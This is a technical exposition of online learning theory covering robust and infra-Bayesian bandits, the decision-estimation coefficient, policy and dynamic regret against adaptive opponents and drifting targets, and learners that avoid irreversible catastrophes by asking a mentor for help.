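Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, starts with all hypotheses and picks the one with the highest worst-case value. It plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a large part of the remaining hypotheses, then discards those and repeats the process with the rest. The learner has regret in those rounds only if the arm yields less than the hypothesis guarantees, and in that case the outcomes are evidence against the hypothesis.

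The bound covers hypotheses that impose linear equations on the mean outcome. Let Z be the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W the number of independent equations. A scale parameter R depends on how the equations vary with the hypothesis. Another parameter, S, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how steeply the equations cut through the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. If they only graze the boundary, S is close to zero, and a small error in an equation can greatly change which outcomes it allows. With finitely many outcomes, and ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is of order

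Z²R√(WT)/S.

If the problem also has a positive gap, suitably defined, regret grows only logarithmically with T. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy reduced the factor Z² to Z, which lowers the bound tenfold for a ten-dimensional class.

The theorem needs equations, but the range from 0.4 to 0.8 for arm A is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy warns that hypotheses stated as inequalities on the mean reward often have poor regret bounds. For example, suppose that arms x and hypotheses θ are directions in d dimensions, and hypothesis θ guarantees a mean reward of at least x·θ − 0.5. The best arm is θ, which guarantees 0.5. Nature can give a reward of exactly 0 for every arm that guarantees no more than 0, and each such round rules out only the hypotheses close to the arm played. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in ten million is close enough to θ to guarantee more than 0. If the mean reward were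 exactly x·θ, every round would provide information about θ. Inequalities are not a problem in the example with arms A and B, because with only two arms the learner can run Exp3.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy's improvement comes from a general theory that also covers reinforcement learning. The theory builds on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses, which assign a single distribution to each action. The coefficient measures how much regret a learner must risk in one round to avoid missing useful information.

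Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, arm B has a known mean of 0.5, and the learner currently estimates arm A's mean at 0.4. The learner picks a probability of playing A. An opponent then picks A's true mean, which must be hard to distinguish from the estimate. The probability of playing A, multiplied by the squared Hellinger distance ½Σ(√p − √q)² between A's estimated and true reward distributions, must be at most ε², which is 0.001 in this example.

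- If the learner never plays A, the opponent can set A's mean to 1, because the learner would never notice. The expected regret of the round is 0.5.
- If the learner always plays A, the opponent can move the mean by only about 0.04. The worst regret is 0.14, with A's mean at about 0.36.
- If the learner plays A with probability 0.12, the worst regret is about 0.026, which is as low as it can be.

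The coefficient is therefore 0.026. In general, it is the lowest worst-case regret that any choice of probabilities achieves against the hypotheses that are hard to distinguish from the current estimate. Appel and Kosoy make three changes for credal sets:

1. The distance runs from the estimate to the nearest distribution in the hypothesis's set, so a hypothesis whose set contains the estimate is at distance zero.
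2. The learner's expected reward is computed under the estimate, because a hypothesis supplies only a worst case.
3. The cutoff is gradual. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, at half weight.

The algorithm updates its estimate in every round, discards hypotheses that have been too far from the estimates in total, and then plays the probabilities that attain the coefficient. Let β bound the total squared distance between the estimates and the true hypothesis. With ε = √(β/T), regret is at most

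2T × coefficient + α,

plus a small term for the chance that the estimator fails. The term α bounds the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward. Ordinary hypotheses do not need this separate term, because an accurate estimate also predicts the reward well. But suppose the true hypothesis says that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction fits the hypothesis perfectly and is still 0.1 too high in every round.

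The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and an extra bettor, the pessimist, profits whenever the market overstates the reward. The algorithm sets the market forecast so that total wealth stays constant whatever the outcome. No bettor can keep winning for long, which limits both kinds of error. For M hypotheses and a failure probability of δ, β is ln(2M/δ) and α is of order √T. This β is close to what Bayesian updating achieves in the ordinary case.

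If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, regret is of order T × √(β/T) = √(βT). If it shrinks more slowly, the upper and lower bounds are further apart than in the theory for ordinary hypotheses.

| Coefficient shrinks as | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

These bounds are still enough to decide whether a class is learnable, meaning that regret can grow as T raised to a power below 1. A class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the learner can keep α and β small, and it is not learnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

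The theory also gives a bound for robust Markov decision processes, in which nature picks the next state and the reward from a credal set that depends on the current state and action. With s states, a actions and episodes of length H, regret over T episodes is of order H√(s³aT), up to logarithmic factors, provided the rewards of an episode are suitably bounded. The best earlier bound, of order H²(saT²)^(1/3), has an extra factor of H because it does not make this assumption. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds s⁷a, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T.

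### Learning in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak partly answered the corresponding question for linear robust bandits. In their setting, arms x lie in one ball and outcomes y in another, the reward is linear in both, and the true hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the mean outcome. The vectors (1, x, mean outcome) that satisfy these equations lie in a fixed subspace, which the learner has to find.

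A simple version of the algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of vectors that fit past observations and plays in blocks of n rounds. For each arm, it considers the outcomes whose vectors lie inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has no such outcomes, the algorithm plays it to find out more. Otherwise it plays the arm with the best worst case over these outcomes. At the end of the block, if the vector w for the average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm adds wwᵀ to the matrix V that defines the ellipsoid, which stretches the ellipsoid to include w.

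Each enlargement at least doubles the determinant of V, which cannot grow indefinitely because the vectors have bounded length. The number of enlargements is therefore of order log n. A block that ends in an enlargement can add order n to the regret. In the other blocks, the average outcome is one the learner had allowed for, and regret is about 1/√n per round, the size of the noise in an average of n outcomes. Total regret is of order n log n + T/√n. With n = T^(2/3), this is of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

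Waiting for the end of a block is wasteful if the outcomes are clearly surprising after a few rounds. The improved algorithm measures the surprise of an average outcome by p = wᵀV⁻¹w, which is above 1 outside the ellipsoid. It ends the block as soon as the number of rounds played times p reaches 1. A surprise of 0.01 must persist for 100 rounds, while a surprise of 1 ends the block immediately. The learner chooses the arm with the highest score, where

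score = minimum over all outcomes of (reward + λp).

The penalty λp replaces the sharp boundary of the ellipsoid. Each block then adds about λ to the regret, and each round adds about 1/λ. There are on the order of log T blocks, so setting λ = √T gives regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors, or about 1,000 in the same example. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, and their lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve the dependence on T by more than logarithmic factors.

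Finding the best arm means maximizing, over arms, a minimum over outcomes. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximization with a quadratic objective and a few quadratic constraints. Such problems can be hard, but a 2016 algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves this type in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

Small changes to the setting remove this advantage. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time solution would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one.

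| Change to the setting | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Outcomes in a simplex instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| Arms in a simplex instead of a ball | Easy: run Exp3 on the corners |
| Arms in a general polytope | NP-hard |
| Equations that multiply the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters together | NP-hard |

In the hard cases, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently find the arm with the highest worst-case expectation. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding that arm is easy but learning is still hard. The result for simplex outcomes matters most. A simplex represents the distributions over a finite list of outcomes, such as a patient's symptoms, so this result means that their efficient algorithm does not extend to the general problem with such outcomes.

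Kosoy and Pathak say that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the bound to √T after they gave it their notes. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix, which Kosoy and Pathak revised over several rounds. Because the result is so recent, an independent check of those proofs would be valuable.

### What the learner must still get right

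Partial hypotheses still require a weaker form of realizability, because at least one of them must be true. Suppose the learner's only hypothesis is that arm A has a mean reward of at least 0.6 and arm B has a mean reward of 0.5, but A's mean reward is actually 0.3. The learner plays A in every round and collects about 300 over 1,000 rounds, instead of the 500 it would get from B. Its regret bound does not apply, and more data cannot correct the error because the class contains no other hypothesis. Exp3 would switch to B. For a short list of arms, a guarantee in hindsight therefore protects the learner better.

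A designer can make a hypothesis safer by enlarging its credal sets, but this lowers the worst-case value V. In the extreme case, the hypothesis allows every outcome, V is the lowest possible reward, and every learner has zero or negative regret. Less extreme sets can still make the learner overly cautious. If the hypothesis allows A's mean to lie between 0.4 and 0.8 and the true mean is always 0.6, a learner that plays B earns 0.1 less per round than it would by playing A, yet has no regret against V.

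Appel and Kosoy have a partial answer. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret against all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the class also contains the hypothesis that A pays exactly 0.6, playing B forever has a regret of 0.1 per round against that hypothesis, so the learner must discover that A is better. The learner is then timid only about what none of the hypotheses captures. Grünwald and Halpern add that the worst-case rule is often less pessimistic than it sounds, because it frequently makes the same recommendation as a Bayesian whose prior is as noncommittal as the known facts allow.

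Adding sharper hypotheses makes estimation only slightly harder. Multiplying the number of hypotheses by 1,000 raises β by only ln 1,000, or about 7. But sharper hypotheses can also raise the decision-estimation coefficient, as in the example with 100 dimensions, where every hypothesis implies that a good arm exists but the learner has almost no way to find it.

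## Reactive opponents, drifting targets and irreversible actions

Most of the regret bounds so far compare the learner with a fixed choice that faces the same losses. This comparison can mislead if an opponent reacts to the learner, if the best choice changes over time, or if one action has permanent consequences. In each case, a learner can have almost no regret and still do far worse than it could have done.

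### Playing against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 0.6 each if both cooperate, 0.2 each if both defect, and 1 for a player who defects while the other cooperates. Suppose the lone cooperator gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. The table covers 1,000 rounds.

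| Learner | Total payoff | Best fixed action against the same opponent moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 + 999 × 0.2 = 200.8 | 200.8 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

Ordinary regret, also called external regret, holds the opponent's moves fixed. Constant defection has no regret, because cooperating against an opponent who defected in 999 rounds would only have lowered the payoff. Constant cooperation earns three times as much but has a regret of 400, because the calculation assumes that the opponent would have kept cooperating even if the learner had defected in all 1,000 rounds. Poland and Hutter (2005) cite this game in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* as a case where the standard use of expert advice seems a bad idea.

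Any algorithm with low regret learns to defect here, because cooperating earns at least 0.2 less than defecting in each round, whatever the opponent does. Hedge's regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 19, so it cooperates at most 93 times on average and earns at most about 275.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the opponent react to the comparator too. Write ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t after the learner has played x₁ to xₜ. Policy regret is

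Σₜ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ ℓₜ(x, …, x).

The second sum is what the learner would have lost by playing x from the start, given the opponent's reactions to x. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation has no policy regret, while constant defection has a policy regret of 600 − 200.8 = 399.2.

No learner can keep policy regret below order T against every opponent with unlimited memory. The opponent in the proof only needs to remember the first move. Let y be an action that the learner plays in the first round with probability p > 0. If the learner starts with y, every later loss is 1, and otherwise every later loss is 0. The learner's expected loss is about pT, but playing any other action in every round would have given zero loss. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

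Low policy regret is possible if the opponent's memory covers only m rounds, so that each loss depends on the current action and the m before it. Tit-for-tat has a memory of one round. The learner takes a standard bandit algorithm, repeats each action it chooses for a batch of τ rounds, and reports only the batch's average loss back to the algorithm. Earlier actions affect only the first m rounds of a batch. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and τ is greater than m, the policy regret is at most

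τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. With Exp3, the best τ is of order T^(1/3), and the policy regret is of order T^(2/3). For two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, a batch lasts 47 rounds and the bound is about 42,700. Against tit-for-tat, a batch of defection at this length earns at most 0.22 per round and a batch of cooperation at least 0.58, so the algorithm learns to cooperate. It earns at least 557,000 on average, while constant defection earns about 200,000.

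### Why the rate is T^(2/3)

Arora, Dekel and Tewari left open whether a better rate was possible. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) and *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) showed that the rate cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors. Both studied a learner that incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action, which is a special case of facing an opponent with a memory of one round.

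In their construction, the losses of all actions follow the same random path, except that the best action's loss is always lower by T^(−1/3). A learner that stays with one action sees only the random path and learns nothing about the difference. To detect a difference this small, it has to switch about T^(2/3) times, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. If it switches much less often, it cannot identify the best action and loses of order T^(−1/3) per round, or T^(2/3) over T rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used an ordinary random walk, which can go far outside the usual range of losses. Dekel and colleagues designed a walk that keeps the losses between 0 and 1.

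The next table gives the best achievable policy regret, up to logarithmic factors.

| Opponent | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes all losses in advance | √T | √T |
| Fixes all losses in advance, and each switch costs 1 | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Has a memory of two or more rounds | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Has unlimited memory | T | T |

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved the lower bound for bounded memory and full information with losses whose range may drift over time.

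### Opponents with a fixed response rule

Later work found faster rates for opponents whose way of reacting never changes, though it could not improve the T^(2/3) rate in general. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games played in episodes of several steps, where both players' actions affect the next state. The learner can achieve policy regret of order √T if the opponent applies a fixed rule to the learner's last m policies and responds similarly to similar policies. Without the similarity condition, the learner may have to try a large share of its policies one by one. With two actions, ten states and five steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵.

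*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to learners that see only part of the state, provided their observations reveal enough about the rest. The learner keeps each policy until it reaches a time limit or the data contradict the model used to choose it. Because the learner rarely changes policy, an opponent that remembers m episodes adds only a term of order mH ln T to the regret, where H is the number of steps per episode. A lower bound of order √T holds even against a fixed opponent with no memory.

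These results compare the learner with one fixed policy. Liu and colleagues let the comparator react to the whole history of play and change over time, so tit-for-tat can be a comparator. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have low regret by this definition and each earn 0.6 per round. Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve low regret in general unless the comparator changes slowly and both the comparator and the opponents have imperfect memories. If the influence of past moves fades exponentially, a learner that can solve a hard optimization problem can achieve low regret. They also give an efficient algorithm, which requires the opponents to change slowly too.

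Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) showed in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that a learner cannot always have low policy regret and low ordinary regret at once. A short proof uses a tit-for-tat opponent. To earn close to 0.6 per round against it, the learner must cooperate in at least about half the rounds, and each of these rounds adds at least 0.2 to its ordinary regret.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears if both players use stable algorithms such as Hedge, whose choices depend little on the last few moves. This does not restore cooperation, because their comparator changes only the learner's most recent moves, and a stable opponent hardly reacts to those. In the prisoner's dilemma, two Hedge learners both end up defecting and earn 0.2 per round.

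### When the best choice changes

Suppose that over 10,000 rounds, expert A loses 0 in each of the first 5,000 rounds and 1 in each of the rest, while expert B does the reverse. Hedge soon puts nearly all its weight on A, and A's lead takes the entire second half to disappear. Hedge's total loss is 5,000.5 and each expert's is 5,000, so Hedge's regret is only 0.5. A learner that switched from A to B halfway through would have lost nothing.

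Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of choices u₁, …, u_T instead of a single one:

Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(uₜ).

Adaptive regret is the highest ordinary regret over any interval of consecutive rounds. In the example, Hedge's dynamic regret against the switching sequence is 5,000.5. Its adaptive regret is at least 4,971, because it lost that much in the second half while B lost nothing. A learner with low regret on every interval also has low dynamic regret against a comparator that rarely switches, because its dynamic regret is at most the sum of its regrets on the intervals between switches.

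One remedy is to run Hedge with each sequence that switches at most once as a separate expert. The example has N = 20,000 such sequences, so the regret against the best of them is at most √(T ln N/2), or about 223, and the learner loses at most 223 instead of 5,000. For bandit feedback, the Exp3.S algorithm competes with switching sequences without listing them. Arora, Dekel and Tewari combined it with batches to handle drift and a reactive opponent together. When the number of switches and the opponent's memory are fixed, the policy regret is still of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

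For continuous choices, the bound depends on the total distance P that the comparator moves. The proof for online gradient descent follows the squared distance between the learner and the comparator. In a set of width D, moving the comparator by some distance raises this quantity by at most 2D times that distance. With gradients of length at most G, the dynamic regret is therefore at most

(D² + 2DP)/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

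and the best step size η lowers this to G√(T(D² + 2DP)). With D = G = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 100 for a fixed comparator and 500 for one that moves a total distance of 12. The best step size depends on P. With the step size for a fixed comparator, the bound at P = 12 would be 1,300.

### Drift that looks like corruption

Suppose a sensor reads 0 for a long time, then 1 for k rounds, then 0 again. Either the measured quantity moved to 1 and back, or the sensor failed k times. If the learner's estimate in one of these k rounds is w, between 0 and 1, its error is 1 − w if the quantity drifted and w if the reading was corrupted. These two errors sum to 1, so over the k rounds the learner's total error is at least k/2 in one of the two cases.

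A learner that reduces its error in one case increases it in the other, unless it has other information about what caused the change. For example, the weighted Kalman filter described earlier withstood a wild reading but was very slow to correct a bad starting estimate.

Choosing a step size involves a similar trade-off between following drift and averaging out ordinary noise. The next table shows the total distance between a learner's estimate and the true mean over a million rounds. With a step size of 1/t, the estimate is the average of all readings so far.

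| Step size | Constant mean, noise variance 1 | Mean jumps by 1 halfway, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 1,600 | 347,000 |
| 0.001 | 17,800 | 1,000 |

Clipping limits the damage from false readings. If the learner shortens every gradient longer than 5 to length 5, a single false reading moves the estimate by at most about 0.005 at a step size of 0.001. The resulting error adds up to about 5 while later readings correct the estimate, however large the false reading was.

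Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online robust non-stationary estimation*, analyse clipped gradient steps on data that are heavy-tailed, drifting and corrupted at the same time. They describe their guarantee as the first for an online method to cover all three. It requires the following conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex and smooth.
- The learner knows an upper limit on the length of the expected gradient.
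- The gradient noise has a finite variance, which the learner need not know.
- The set of possible estimates is bounded, if there is any corruption.
- The adversary chooses the data distributions and its rules for corrupting the data before the first round.

With high probability, the total distance from the moving target then grows more slowly than T, provided the drift and the number of corrupted rounds are small enough. For a step size proportional to 1/√T, the bound is of order T^(5/6) even without drift or corruption. It stays below linear growth only if fewer than about T^(1/4) rounds are corrupted, which is 32 when T is a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. This limit is far more pessimistic than the mean-estimation example. In simulations over 10,000 rounds, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy found that larger steps worked better as drift or corruption increased, which agrees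 with the theory.

Even on stationary data, the theorem's bound with a step size proportional to 1/T is of order T^(2/3), whereas the optimal rate is √T. The theorem also requires the set to be bounded, because an adversary that chooses which rounds to corrupt can force an error of order D in each corrupted round, even without drift.

### A first move that cannot be undone

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory online post, describes two environments. In one, choosing action A in the first round gives the learner the lowest possible loss in every later round, and choosing B gives it the highest. In the other, the effects of A and B are reversed. The post calls an action with irreversible consequences a trap.

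Let the losses be 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the learner plays A first. Compared with the best policy for each environment, its expected regret is about (1 − p)T in one environment and pT in the other. These sum to about T, so the regret is at least about T/2 in one of them. The learner has no information before its first move and cannot undo that move later. Ordinary regret is zero after the first round in both environments, as it was against the opponent who remembered only the first move.

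Changing the comparator can make low regret possible without improving the outcome. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* compares the learner with what an expert could achieve from the same situation. A learner already in the trap then has no regret, because no expert could get out either. Regret against the worst-case value has a similar limitation, since opening with a fair coin flip secures the best worst case but still leads to permanent loss half the time.

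### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

Most theory excludes traps. Typically, it assumes that the environment has finitely many hidden states and that some policy eventually reaches any state from any other. According to the introductory post, a learner can achieve vanishing average regret in every class of such environments. Policy-regret bounds exclude traps by assuming that the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, so a mistake has no effect after that. Restarting each episode from the same initial conditions also limits the damage from a mistake, as in Arora's recent √T bound.

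Poland and Hutter handle reactive environments with infinitely many experts by giving the chosen expert control for longer and longer periods. They prove a convergence rate of t^(−1/10), which is still about 0.25 after a million rounds, ignoring constants. They say it can be improved to almost t^(−1/3). No such method helps if the first mistake is irreversible, such as destroying the equipment or killing someone.

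### Relying on a prior

A prior at least determines what the learner should do. If the learner considers the first environment 90 per cent likely, opening with A gives the lowest expected regret, 0.1T. But in the other environment, opening with A leads to regret T, and the learner cannot undo the choice, whatever it observes later. The Bayes-optimal policy, which minimizes expected regret under the prior, is also usually too hard to compute.

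The introductory post shows that a bad prior can do lasting damage even without traps. In its example, the observations spell out a Morse code message promising a large reward if the learner keeps taking an action with a small loss. The promise is false, and a new one follows. Under a suitable prior, only hypotheses in which the promise is true make the message likely, so the Bayes-optimal policy keeps obeying for a substantial part of its lifetime. Every hypothesis in the learner's class allows recovery, but the class does not contain the real environment.

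### Asking for advice

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner can consult a mentor a limited number of times. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. A low average risk is not enough, because an ordinary regret of √T over 10,000 rounds would allow an extra risk of 1 per cent per round. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 10,000 rounds would then be at most 0.99^10,000, which is less than 10^(−43).

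Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online model, the learner can come arbitrarily close to the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe while the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero. Real-valued thresholds are not learnable in this model because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

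*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to environments with irreversible dynamics. The learner asks for help in unfamiliar states and follows an ordinary online algorithm in states close to those where it has already asked a relevant question.

A rough calculation shows how the two parts work together. Suppose states are numbers between 0 and 1, the online algorithm makes √T mistakes, and a mistake within distance ε of a relevant earlier question carries a risk of at most ε. With ε = T^(−3/4), the total risk from mistakes is at most T^(−1/4), and the learner needs about T^(3/4) questions for unfamiliar states. Over 10,000 rounds, the total risk is at most 10 per cent, and the learner asks about unfamiliar states in at most about 10 per cent of rounds. Over 100 million rounds, both figures fall to 1 per cent. If states had many features,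 the learner would need far more questions, because many more states can be far apart.

In the two-environment example, one question before the first move is enough if the mentor knows which environment it is. If the mentor is wrong, the learner follows the advice into the trap but has no regret relative to the mentor.
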